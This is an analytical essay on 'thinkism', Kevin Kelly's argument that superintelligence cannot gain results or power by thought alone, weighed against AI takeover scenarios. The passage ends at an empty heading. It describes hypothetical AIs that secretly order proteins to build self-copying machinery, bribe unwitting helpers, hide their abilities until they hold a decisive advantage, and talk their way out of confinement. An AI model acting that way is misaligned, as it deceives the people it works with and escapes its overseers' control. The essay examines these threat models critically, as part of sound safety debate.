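# Thinkism: whether intelligence can produce power without resources and experiments

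## The scenario under dispute and the words used to discuss it

Thinkism is the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone, without work in the physical world. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, coined the word in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. He used it to criticize the expectation that the first machine more intelligent than humans would transform the world almost at once. Later critics raised a similar objection to stories in which an artificial intelligence (AI) overpowers humanity, saying that they take for granted the money, laboratories and helpers the AI would need. Defenders answer that intelligence includes the ability to acquire these things.

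Kelly took his main example from "Why Work Toward the Singularity", an essay on the website of the Singularity Institute, an American nonprofit. These writers used "the Singularity" to mean the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence and the upheaval they expected to follow. In the passage Kelly quotes, an AI absorbs all the unused computing power on the internet within hours. A few hours later it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins, so it can predict what shape a given chain of amino acids will fold into. It then emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that make such chains for online customers. Two days later a courier delivers the proteins. Once someone mixes them, they assemble themselves into a tiny device that responds to sound and can build more advanced nanotechnology, or molecular-scale machinery.

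The thinking in this story takes hours and the delivery takes two days, so the story does include some delay from the physical world. But the first batch of proteins works, and the AI never has to study a failed design, change it and order again. Much of the later argument concerns how many such rounds a real project would need. Kelly also picked out a remark in the essay that humans too could probably overcome the difficulties, "given hundreds of years to think about it". He called this picture of problems being solved by thinking "thinkism".

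### Who wrote such scenarios, and why

The idea is older than the institute. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. He called the resulting runaway process an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) define the term as a chain of events that leads, fairly rapidly, from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. In his answer to Edge's question *What Will Change Everything?* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a version that starts from a "seed AI", a program good enough at programming to improve itself. Each improved version would take less time to produce the next, and the process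 might reach superintelligence in weeks or even hours. Bostrom also allowed for a gradual transition with several centres of power.

Good's argument is about *designing* machines. Someone or something must also build and test them, and it is not obvious that these are intellectual activities in the same sense. The gap between a design and a working result may be small for a program that only has to rewrite its own code, but it could be wide for one that needs a new kind of chip or a protein nobody has made before.

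Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, did much to popularise the word "Singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He expected sudden change because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection is slow because it works through trials in the world itself, while humans can run through "what ifs" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a machine that ran such simulations at much higher speed would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals, perhaps within a month or two, or a day or two. The analogy is reasonable, but a mental simulation is only as reliable as the knowledge that goes into it, and humans got much of theirs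 by trying things out. Vinge wrote mostly to give a warning. He thought human extinction was possible and doubted that anyone could prevent the Singularity.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil was more optimistic. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that technology improves exponentially and that the rate of improvement itself grows, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. In *Reinventing humanity* he expected advances in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to virtually eliminate disease and radically extend life. He dated the Singularity to 2045, when, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Technological singularity*, he expects machine intelligence to far exceed all human brainpower combined. Kelly reports that Kurzweil was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living to see it. Kurzweil's forecast depends on trends across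 whole industries over decades, so it is much less exposed to Kelly's objection than the institute's passage, in which a single AI does nearly everything in less than a week.

The passage came from the circle around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999) had proposed an institution to bring the Singularity about. The Singularity Institute followed in July 2000. Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, complained that Kurzweil only wanted to predict the event, not influence it. The institute, by contrast, described itself as a nonprofit "devoted solely to creating the Singularity", in a text reproduced by Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*. Because technology is a product of intelligence, the institute argued, smarter minds would make still smarter minds and the effect would snowball. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Dreams of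 Transcendence*, quoted from an unpublished work of his own in which the Singularity is the best hope for humanity and promises every person freedom from pain and endless growth.

By the time of *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Yudkowsky, Anna Salamon and colleagues, the institute's stated aim had changed to reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The protein story remained in use, but it now illustrated how humanity might lose control instead of promoting the Singularity. A commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a later version in which Yudkowsky's superintelligence looks for the fastest way to increase its "real-world power", does not bother with money, and again sends its orders to the online laboratories.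 The present-day case still links intelligence to power through technology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, attributes a great deal of a smarter-than-human AI's expected power to its ability to advance science and technology.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, explains why the dispute matters in practice. If an AI could quickly transform the world after passing some threshold of intelligence, people have reason to put more resources into making AI friendly to humans beforehand. Otherwise, they would have time to observe the first such machines and correct mistakes.

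### Intelligence, power and resources

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, and EBSCO's reference article defines it in much the same way. Some writers include more in the definition. Bostrom, in his answer to Edge, said that superintelligence would "by definition" be much better at inventing than people are. Kelly could not accept that without giving up his case, since he thinks invention takes prototypes and failures as well as ideas. It is safer to define superintelligence by thinking ability alone and to require a separate argument that it would succeed in the world.

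Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including against opposition. A chess program that beats every human champion has superhuman skill but no power, because nothing outside the game depends on its moves. Resources are whatever thought needs to produce outcomes: money, computing power, equipment, materials, energy, legal standing and people's cooperation. Legal standing matters because a business may refuse to deal with a customer that cannot open an account or sign a contract. The AI in the institute's passage uses other people's idle computers and depends on laboratories that accept its orders, a way to pay them and a person at the delivery address.

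A takeover story is a step-by-step account of how an AI could overpower humanity. Such stories usually end with the AI gaining what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that nobody can stop its holder from doing as it wishes. An AI could have a good deal of power and still fall well short of this, as large companies and most armies do. Evidence that an AI can earn money or break into a computer is therefore evidence that it can gain power, but much weaker evidence that it could gain enough to defeat everyone else.

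Kelly uses "calendar time" to mean time in the outside world, in which cells divide and parcels travel. A fast computer can do far more thinking in a given stretch of calendar time than a person can. In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers supposes that his laboratory finishes a human-level AI around noon one Friday and that everyone goes off to celebrate, leaving the computers running. He estimates that electronics are six to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain. At the lower figure, a million times, the AI would do nearly 8,000 years of thinking by nine o'clock on Monday morning. A bacterial culture that needs three days to grow would still not be ready, because only 69 hours would have passed.

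### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits output, so that more of the other inputs adds little. Computer engineers have a formula for the effect. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, who designed computers at IBM, pointed out that adding processors to a machine speeds up only the part of a job that the processors can share, and that the rest soon dominates the running time. Let the whole job take one unit of time, let *p* be the share of the work that becomes faster, and let *s* be the factor by which it does so. The fast part now takes *p/s* and the remainder still takes 1 − *p*. Dividing the old time by the new gives Amdahl's law:

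speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p/s*)

Suppose thinking takes half the time in a research project and experiments take the other half. Thinking ten times faster makes the whole project about 1.8 times faster. Infinitely fast thinking makes it twice as fast, because the experiments take as long as before.

Much of the critique rests on this arithmetic, which is sound. Its weak point is the assumption that the experimental half of the job stays the same. Applying Amdahl's law this way treats intelligence as speed, and Vinge had already seen that speed might matter less than quality. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better mind, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking would ever add up to a human insight. A better mind might reach the same result with a tenth of the experiments, run experiments in parallel,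 or build faster instruments. *Think Twice* relies on such possibilities, each of which shrinks the part of the job that the formula holds fixed. Economists treat the same question more generally with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

The formula does not measure what is eventually achievable, since a project that runs only twice as fast as before still finishes.

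### Three claims that need different evidence

People on both sides of the debate tend to conflate three claims: that an AI cannot become powerful overnight, that its rise will be slow, and that it can never gain power without human consent. Kelly shifts between time scales in this way when he tells readers in his opening line not to worry about the Singularity in their lifetime, then attacks a scenario that takes a few days. *Think Twice* defends a transformation within "years or even months", which could happen even if Kelly is right about the first week.

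A critic need only identify one unavoidable step that takes longer than a night to show that an AI cannot become powerful overnight. The relevant evidence includes the minimum time a laboratory takes to fill an order or a cell takes to divide, and whether a complicated design ever works at the first attempt. Critics start with an advantage on this claim because a takeover within days leaves no time for even a few failures. The exception would be a route to power that relies entirely on computers and existing machines.

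It is much harder to establish that the rise will be *slow*, in the sense of taking many years. Suppose the AI in the institute's passage needed a hundred rounds of design and delivery, one after another, at two days each. It would finish in about six and a half months. That would contradict the institute's account, but it would still be far less time than the decades some people had counted on. A critic has to show that the waits add up to years and that a superintelligence could not shorten them. This requires evidence about how many experiments difficult problems take, how many can run at once, and how quickly anyone can build new laboratories and factories.

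Whether people consent to an AI's rise is a separate question from how fast it rises. An AI might rise over thirty years against everyone's wishes, or within a month because governments and companies gave it everything it asked for. The question of consent is whether it could obtain resources by deceit, theft or hire from people who would refuse if they understood its purpose, and whether those people would notice in time to take the resources back. The relevant evidence concerns fraud, persuasion, computer security and the conduct of AI systems that already have some access to the world. Vinge's argument against locking up a superhuman machine also bears on this question. He asked his readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, and had "little doubt" that a prisoner with years to prepare could offer helpful advice that would incidentally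 set him free. He offered no test of this, but the slow metabolism of cells, which is central to Kelly's case about medicine, would not prevent such an escape.

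## Kevin Kelly's argument that thinking alone produces no results

Kelly's post on The Technium of 29 September 2008 is short and informal, and he argues mostly by example. He attributes the expectation of a sudden Singularity to "a confusion between intelligence and work". He does not define work, but he evidently means running experiments, building prototypes and equipment, and finding out what fails. He writes that an intelligence that does none of this "can have thoughts but not results".

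Kelly imagines that on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's ninety-seventh birthday, people recognise that an AI on the web is smarter than humans. He says "not much" would happen the next day.

Kelly sees nothing in the universe or in human minds that would prevent people from building a machine as smart as a human, and he thinks a smarter one is probable, though less certain. In 2008 he thought Google would probably create it, possibly long before 2045. He also grants that it would speed up science, as ordinary computers already had, and that it would ask questions no human would think of. He disagrees with Kurzweil and the Singularity Institute about what such a machine could get done, and how soon.

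### The argument in steps

Kelly did not set out his case formally, but the following version stays close to what he wrote:

1. To solve a problem such as ageing or nuclear fusion, one needs a correct account of how the thing works.
2. Existing data are not enough to settle that account, however intelligent the reader.
3. Only experiments on the real thing can supply the missing data. Simulations offer no way round this, because someone must check them against the thing they simulate.
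4. Experiments take calendar time, and faster thinking does not shorten them.
5. Hard problems need many experiments, some of which cannot begin until others have finished.

Conclusion: a smarter-than-human AI will not solve such problems the moment it appears.

Kelly's argument depends mostly on its second premise, that nobody, "no matter how super duper", could work out how the human body functions by reading all the scientific literature and contemplating it. He says thought alone will not reveal how a cell ages, or how it loses its telomeres, the protective caps on the ends of its chromosomes. He asserts this more than he argues for it. The failure of human readers to do it is weak evidence that a far more capable reader would also fail. Protein folding, which the institute's AI was supposed to solve in hours, later turned out to be largely predictable by software trained on structures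 that laboratories had already measured.

Kelly's premise has a better defence than the one he gives. If two theories of ageing fit every observation anyone has made, no amount of intelligence can show from those observations which theory is true. Someone has to make a new observation for which the theories predict different results. This is a point of logic, so it applies even to a superintelligence. But it does not establish how many problems are like this, and Kelly assumes that ageing and cancer are.

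Kelly's fusion example mixes two delays, one from missing data and one from construction. He says no AI could think about all past experiments in nuclear *fission* and come up with working fusion in a day. This test is slightly unfair, since physicists have also run fusion experiments for decades and the AI could read those results too. But even if the AI deduced a perfect reactor design from them, somebody would still have to build the reactor, which would take time whether or not the second premise is true.

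The particle collider combines both delays, because physicists have to build an enormous machine before they can collect the data. Kelly overstates the problem when he claims that without one, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new". Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and experimenters at the CERN laboratory near Geneva found it in 2012. Thinking did produce something new and correct, but the theorists couldn't be sure of it until the experiments were done. Kelly's argument requires only that thinking can't confirm a theory without experiments, at least for problems where acting on a wrong theory would have serious consequences.

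Biological experiments take "years, or months, or at least days", Kelly writes, because nobody can speed up the slow metabolism of a cell. He adds that this metabolism is what medicine is trying to improve. A biologist who bred cells with a faster metabolism would get quicker results, but only about those different cells.

Kelly expects people to eventually build simulations of cells that run much faster than real cells, but he objects that the results must still be checked against real cells. If a program simulates a year of a cell's ageing in one minute, a laboratory can check the result for month twelve only against a real cell that has reached that age, which takes a year unless someone has already recorded one. The objection is sound for the first use of a model but weaker for later uses, because a model that has passed its tests can answer many further questions without a new year of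 waiting for each.

### From "no instant results" to "you can relax"

These premises support the conclusion that nothing of this kind happens overnight. If a problem needs even two experiments in succession, and each takes days, the AI cannot solve it on 13 February 2045. But Kelly also says there will be no instant discoveries in the "minute, hour, day or year" after the AI appears. The premises are not enough to rule out discoveries within a year unless he specifies how many successive experiments are needed and how long each takes. Twenty experiments in succession take two months if each lasts three days, five years if each lasts three months, and sixty years if each lasts three years. Kelly's range for the length of an experiment, days to years, includes all three cases, and he describes the number needed only as "many generations of experiments".

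Kelly then concludes, "Because thinkism doesn't work, you can relax". This is a much bigger claim, and it follows only if experiments stay slow even after a superintelligence starts redesigning them. The AI would also have to be unable to get many experiments run at the same time, because ten thousand run side by side take no longer than one. Kelly defends neither assumption, and *Think Twice* criticizes his argument on both points.

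Kelly's concessions also count against relaxing. He accepts that the AI might come long before 2045 and hopes it will significantly speed up discovery. A reader who was thirty in 2008 would be 67 in 2045, with perhaps twenty years to live. If the AI made discovery five times faster, those twenty years would bring as much progress as a century at the old rate. The factor of five is an illustration, but Kelly gives no figure that rules it out.

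A few months later, in *A New Kind of Mind*, his answer to Edge's question for 2009, Kelly wrote that cheap and ubiquitous AI would disrupt people's lives hundreds of times more than electrification did. That is hard to reconcile with "you can relax". In the same answer, printed in Edge's *The World Question Center 2009*, he predicted that "really intelligent instruments" will speed up and alter measurement. A faster instrument can detect a change earlier or measure many more cells at once, and either would shorten a research programme, even though the cells would divide no sooner. Kelly was therefore not committed to the view that experiments stay as slow as they are, although "you can relax" depends on it.

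Kelly's examples are also all problems in natural science. In the 2008 post, he doesn't discuss breaking into computers, making money or persuading people to help. His prediction of "not much" is therefore about laboratories and hospitals, and he gives no reason to extend it to banks or governments.

Kelly's argument is strongest against the hope that provoked it, that a superintelligence would keep Kurzweil alive. Even if Kurzweil lived until 2045, the superintelligence would have a few years at most to cure cancer, heart disease and ageing. A trial that measures whether a treatment lengthens human lives takes about as long as those lives. Running a thousand such trials in parallel would not make them finish sooner, and avoiding the wait would require a reliable early sign that the treatment works. Kurzweil could take an untested treatment, but he would be relying on the AI's first guess.

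Kelly closes the post with a claim that does not depend on the speed of experiments. He says the Singularity is an illusion that always seems near and never arrives. He predicts that superintelligence will come without the immortality and personal nanotechnology people expected from it, and will bring other benefits that they take a long time to appreciate. Looking back, people will say that this was the Singularity. The claim is very difficult to test, because neither a single year without a Singularity nor a great upheaval that people recognised only afterwards would count against it.

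### The 2017 essay

Kelly returned to the subject in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), a *Wired* essay subtitled "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". This time he was responding to audiences at his talks, who kept asking whether AIs would take everyone's jobs and resources and drive humanity extinct. He named Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates among those who thought it possible. He replied that the scenario rests on five assumptions that have no evidence behind them. He rejects the four about the nature of intelligence, denying that intelligence is a single scale on which a machine could overtake people, that any mind is general-purpose, that silicon can reproduce human thinking at a reasonable cost, and that intelligence can grow without limit.

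Thinkism is the fifth assumption, and it is independent of the rest, so someone could reject everything Kelly says about the nature of intelligence and still agree that a superintelligence needs experiments. His first objection creates a problem for the 2008 post, because if "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, as he later maintained, there is no clear day on which people could recognise such a machine and wait to see what happens next.

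The passages on cancer, telomeres, fusion and colliders repeat the 2008 text almost word for word. Kelly now defines thinkism slightly more carefully, as the fallacy that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He also says that experiments yield *contradictory* data, which require further experiments. This explains why some experiments have to wait for others, which he left the reader to infer in 2008.

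Kelly also has a new argument about simulation, which is that a model can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and no one can know in advance whether the omission matters. Adding the missing detail makes the model slower. According to Kelly, a simulation of every molecule in a human body would run more slowly than the body. He is probably right about complete simulations, but few questions require one. An astronomer can predict an eclipse centuries ahead in a fraction of a second while ignoring almost everything about the Moon except its motion. Kelly writes that everything real makes a difference "to some extent", but for many purposes the extent is too small to matter. He accepts that simplified models help researchers pick out the most promising paths. How much they help with a cell depends on how much of the cell a model can safely leave out.

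Kelly's most important addition is to apply the argument to intelligence itself. He answers Good's idea of an intelligence explosion by saying that nobody has evidence that thinking about intelligence is enough to create more of it, and that inventing new kinds of successful minds also takes experiments, data, and trial and error. If he is right, the need for experiments slows the growth of an AI's intelligence as well as its use. But the slow metabolism of cells doesn't limit these experiments, because researchers test a new AI design by running it on computers, and how long a test takes depends on how much computing power they have. Kelly would need a separate reason to think that these experiments take years.

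The essay also has a weakness that the 2008 post mostly avoided, because Kelly now uses thinkism to answer people who fear a takeover but keeps the examples he chose to answer people who hoped for immortality. An AI may well be unable to cure cancer quickly, but that does not show it would be unable to overpower people, since human armies have conquered many countries without being able to cure cancer.

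His ending is more cautious than it was in 2008, when he told people to relax because thinkism does not work. Kelly admits that he could be wrong and that some kind of AI singularity is possible, though he considers it highly unlikely. He agrees with those who worry about superhuman AI that engineers should make AIs friendly and give them values that match ours. He compares the danger to an asteroid strike, which deserves some preparation but should not govern policy on everything else. He now bases his reassurance on a judgement of probability, and the need for experiments is only one of the reasons behind it.

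### A reply that grants the point

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post written in answer to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, concedes Kelly's argument about thinkism almost entirely. The blogger accepts that material constraints could be the main limit on a young AI trying to improve itself. Physical work such as acquiring and refining raw materials is slow, and anyone who expects explosive growth has to make some complicated assumptions about the physical world.

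The blogger answers that an AI's rise does not have to be fast to be dangerous. Steady or even irregular growth could still outpace people's ability to understand what the AI is doing. An AI whose goals conflicted with human values would also have a motive to hide its abilities until it had a decisive advantage. Its rise might then take "years and years" and still look sudden to outsiders. This is a good objection to "you can relax", but it does not refute the claim that results won't be instant.

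The post does not show how the AI would get the resources it needs. The blogger says that a promising, seemingly benevolent AI would have "viable ways around" the material problem, then drops the issue and assumes that the AI has acquired its resources through "some unspecified general villainy". The rest of the post deals with Kelly's and Hoel's claims about the limits of intelligence. Because the post jokes about how the AI gets resources instead of arguing that it could, it does not answer a critic who thinks that resources are the whole difficulty.

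### What Kelly has said since

Kelly does not appear to have revised the 2008 post. His website lists it as modified on 21 November 2025, but the text has no afterword or correction. One image on the page now loads from Substack, where he also publishes, so he may have reissued the piece there. The word was still in use in 2023, when tim.blog's notes to an interview with him, *Kevin Kelly Excellent Advice for Living*, linked to "Thinkism" directly after OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT.

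Kelly has changed his mind somewhat about how well AI works. In 2017 he said he could find no evidence that AI's performance was improving exponentially, only that the resources put into it were. In a 2026 essay on rereading his book *Out of Control*, he wrote that deep learning, the method behind current AI systems, had "worked much better than anyone predicted", according to Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly rereads his big weird book from 1994*. This affects his forecasts about AI more than his argument about thinkism, which was always about what even a very capable machine could not do.

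Kelly still holds that progress depends on instruments. In The Technium's *Without a theory of intelligence*, published in August 2026, he credits the microscope with germ theory and much of the present human lifespan, because it let people see organisms that nobody had known about. The microscope illustrates his case better than the collider did, since no amount of reasoning about disease had let doctors see bacteria. But he then calls AI itself "a new cyclotron", after an early type of particle accelerator. In 2008 he had compared AI to a clever physicist who could learn nothing until someone built the machine, and now he compares it to the machine. The two comparisons are compatible if AI reveals patterns in data that people already hold. In that case, though, existing data contain more than he allowed when he said that reading the literature would never explain the body.

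Kelly still thinks that people will recognise a singularity only in retrospect. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports a podcast conversation in which Kelly gave language as an example, since nobody alive at the time could have announced what it was about to do to human society. He said that every point on an exponential curve looks like the moment just before take-off. He also found it "kind of silly" that people expect AI either to make them immortal or to kill them all, with nothing in between. In the opening of his October 2026 post "Swarm Intelligence", which RSS Parrot's *The Technium* relays, he similarly writes that most AI fifty years from now is more likely to be invisible than to be "one huge AI in the sky".

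Kelly came closest to withdrawing his reassurance in the comments under one of his Substack posts, apparently from early 2026. A reader objected that the important question was never how fast the curve rises. The reader argued that a gradual change can set off a sudden reorganisation, as when steadily cooling water freezes, and that society might go through something similar. Kelly appears to have replied, agreeing and admitting that he had conflated the singularity with an intelligence explosion, which is only one way of reaching it. He added that such a transition could come "any day now". He did not say that an AI could bring it about by thinking alone, so the reply does not contradict his 2008 argument. But a reader who accepts both the argument and the reply can no longer infer from the slowness of experiments that nothing drastic will happen soon.

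## The charge that takeover stories assume the resources they need

Kelly took his examples from medicine and physics, and in 2017 he reused them to reassure people who feared a takeover. Later critics examine the takeover stories themselves, asking at each step where the AI got the money, equipment, materials or help it uses. They complain that storytellers too often write as if a superintelligence already had whatever it needed.

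### The inputs in one short scenario

Yudkowsky gave a shorter version of the protein story in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. The AI again emails its orders to online laboratories, but this time it bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to combine the deliveries. This eventually produces machinery that copies itself, spreads around the world and kills people everywhere at the same moment.

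The AI in this story needs several things besides intelligence:

- computers to run on, with nobody watching closely enough to switch it off
- a customer account and money that suppliers will accept
- suppliers who fill an unusual order without asking what it is for
- a helper with a place to work, who asks nothing and tells nobody
- knowledge of how to build machinery that nobody has ever built
- a design that works the first time, at every stage
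- secrecy until the attack

Some of these are much easier to get than others. Many people will do a small paid job for a stranger online. A design that works the first time is much harder to get, because engineers rarely manage it even with familiar machines. An AI that cared nothing for safety would still want to test its weapon, since a failed attack would warn everyone.

A long list of requirements can make a story improbable even if each one is likely to be met. If the AI has an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of the seven, and these chances are independent, its chance of meeting them all is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent.

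Yudkowsky called his scenario a "lower-bound model", meaning that a real superintelligence would find a plan at least as good. If it had three independent plans, each with a 21 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is about even. But the plans would probably not be independent, because a lack of money and a laboratory would block every plan that needs them. Showing that one scenario is unlikely therefore does little to weaken the general claim, unless most other scenarios need the same missing resource.

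### Whether more thinking produces more science

In many takeover stories, large numbers of AIs do scientific research much faster than people can and so develop weapons that nobody else has. Critics doubt that a shortage of thinking holds research back. The number of academic papers published each year has risen more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, and funding and the number of researchers have also grown greatly, but scientific and economic progress has not obviously sped up. Researchers working separately often make the same discovery at about the same time, which suggests that many ideas depend on earlier work and better data.

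The number of papers is a poor measure of thinking, since academics have strong career reasons to publish even when they have found little. And if discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out, a steady pace may be possible only because so many more people are working. *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (Mukunda 2026), a Bloomberg column by a teacher of leadership at Yale, cites a finding that supports this. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Mukunda offers this as evidence that returns to intelligence diminish, and they do. But chip makers kept doubling the density for decades by hiring more researchers, so the extra thinking did produce progress, although each doubling took more of it.

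Defenders of the takeover stories also point to experience curves. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles. If the percentage is 20, three doublings cut the cost almost in half (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). This regularity suggests that sustained effort reliably brings improvement. But it is awkward evidence that thinking alone would be enough, because the cost falls as output accumulates, and people learn by producing goods and seeing what goes wrong.

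Yudkowsky's favourite example of fast learning is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. That day doesn't include the years its makers spent developing it. Go also has complete and simple rules, so a computer can generate as much experience of the game as it needs. A scientist cannot learn what a new material does through self-play.

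Manufacturing takes time too. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to get from its first design to production at scale, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Both projects had ample money, skilled staff and no need to hide, so critics infer that an AI would need years to build a factory for molecular machines. The examples are good evidence that complicated hardware takes years under present conditions, but weaker evidence of the shortest possible time, because budgets, changes of specification and political approval also delay arms programmes. Defenders add that a much better engineer would need fewer prototypes, and that the AI has to find only one powerful technology for which this is true.

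### How far individual intelligence goes

An individual AI might gain little power from its intelligence even if AIs as a group sped up research. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (where "x-risk" means a risk to humanity's survival or future), Grace (2022) compares a Stone Age genius called Alice with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans because of what other people have discovered, built and organised. If Bob were twice as clever as anyone alive, he could buy somewhat more of the technology that everyone else uses, but it would not be twice as good.

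Grace thinks many people confuse what a clever human can do with what a human society can do. If a hundred thousand people spend several years on a weapon, there is no reason to expect an entity somewhat smarter than one person to produce a better one. The atomic bomb project still took years after it was joined by the mathematician John von Neumann, whom Grace calls "mythically smart".

Her second argument is that greater intelligence brings success less often than the takeover stories suggest. People with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, which is useful but far from domination. Elected politicians are only slightly smarter than the public. Money, allies, social standing and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI may have none of them. If it has no legal rights and its owners keep what it earns, its brilliant work will enrich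 them. Grace knows of no reason to assume that an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh all these disadvantages.

The earnings figures are weak evidence about a superintelligence, because two people thirty IQ points apart still have very similar minds, and few clever people devote their lives to getting as much money or control as possible. Grace anticipates the first objection, arguing that human abilities vary more than people think. In chess, the gap between the best and worst human players is large compared with the gap between an amateur and someone moving at random. This shows that skill at chess varies widely, but nobody knows how much control over the world a similar gap in general ability would bring.

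Grace limits her argument to systems somewhat more capable than the best human, and she concedes that AIs would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and coordinating with one another. She also says the outcome depends on the total amount of thinking the AIs can do. She thinks a group slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but a group equal to a million human civilisations probably could. Her argument is therefore a reason to expect a period in which capable AIs have little power, but not a reason to expect this to remain true once there are vastly more of them.

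### Capability without power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the word "superintelligence" hides this gap. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish capability from power and argue that humans are powerful because of their tools rather than their raw intelligence. A system might be capable of running a power station, for example, but it has no power over the station until somebody connects it to the controls.

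A guide to the essay in their newsletter, which is also called AI as Normal Technology, describes a long chain of causes between a more capable AI and any effect on society. Companies have to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. Air traffic controllers still use mid-twentieth-century technology, although better equipment exists and the drawbacks of doing without it are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI cannot remove such limits by improving its own design, because the limits lie outside it. For the same reason, they do not expect self-improvement to lead to superintelligence.

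This argument is broader than Kelly's, which relied on the time experiments take. Narayanan and Kapoor also include slow institutions and people's reluctance to change, and their argument applies even to AIs that have already mastered science. But air traffic control changes slowly because those in charge follow rules and wait for permission. An AI trying to seize power would have no reason to do either, so a slow approval process would protect people only if the AI could not get around it.

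Narayanan and Kapoor partly acknowledge this when they write that many of the limits "are (and should be)" external to AI systems. They call their view a prescription as much as a prediction. As a prescription, it means keeping AIs away from controls, money and authority they do not need. If companies ignore the advice because handing over control is profitable, capability could turn into power much faster than we would expect from the history of earlier technologies.

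Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, rejects the takeover stories more completely. In *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, he calls artificial general intelligence, or AI with human-like ability across all subjects, an illusion that distracts from the real problems of digital governance. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper?* (2024) introduces an earlier version of his paper and lists the three fallacies he finds in the stories: that a machine can have general intelligence at all, that machines have human desires such as self-preservation, and that superior calculation would bring control over physical resources. Only the third concerns thinkism, and someone who expects machines to develop general intelligence and dangerous goals can still question how they would get the resources they need.

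### Starting with less than everyone else

Timothy B. Lee, an AI journalist, accepts more of Yudkowsky's case than Mueller does. His article *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, in Understanding AI, reviews *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Lee takes the prospect of superhuman AI seriously and agrees that engineers cannot reliably give an AI the goals they want. He thinks the weakest step in the argument is from superhuman intelligence to enough power to kill everyone.

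Yudkowsky and Soares often compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game of chess against a computer. Lee objects that chess players can see the whole board and start with equal armies, so a small difference in skill can decide the game. A rogue AI would have to act on incomplete information and would begin with a "massive material disadvantage" against governments and large companies, which would not want to give up their power. He also expects people to have rival AIs on their side, and he doubts that even a superintelligence could steer elections at will.

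A disadvantage at the start need not last. Most successful companies and revolutionary movements began with far less than their established rivals. They usually grew in view of people who could have stopped them but did not notice, did not care or hoped to benefit. Lee's point is stronger if governments recognise a rogue AI while it is still weak than if it can grow under the cover of ordinary business.

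Lee also accuses the book of inconsistency. In its early chapters, Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers grow modern AIs through training instead of crafting them, and so cannot foresee how they will behave. They compare training to evolution and say that nobody can predict the details of such a process "no matter how clever you are". Elsewhere, their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to master the language of DNA well enough to design new forms of life. Lee points out that living things are also products of evolution, and he thinks they are too complex for anyone to understand or control fully.

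The two claims are less contradictory than Lee suggests. Foreseeing what evolution will produce is harder than altering an existing organism. Nobody could have predicted the bacteria in the human gut from first principles, yet biologists routinely make such bacteria produce human insulin. An AI also would not need to understand an organism fully to use it. But this defence shows only that designing life is possible. It does not support the figure of a week, and the biologists who made bacteria produce insulin relied on experiments.

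Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge about resources by saying that the main difficulty in biological technology lies more in understanding the design language than in making the tools. They describe trees as "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood". Given the right design, a living cell can build its own machinery and copy itself from cheap ingredients, so whoever has the design needs very little else. Nature does manufacture in this way, but it is still doubtful that anyone, however clever, could get a radically new design right without many failed attempts. On this point Lee relies on Kelly's view that predictions need slow and error-prone tests.

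### The Manhattan Project

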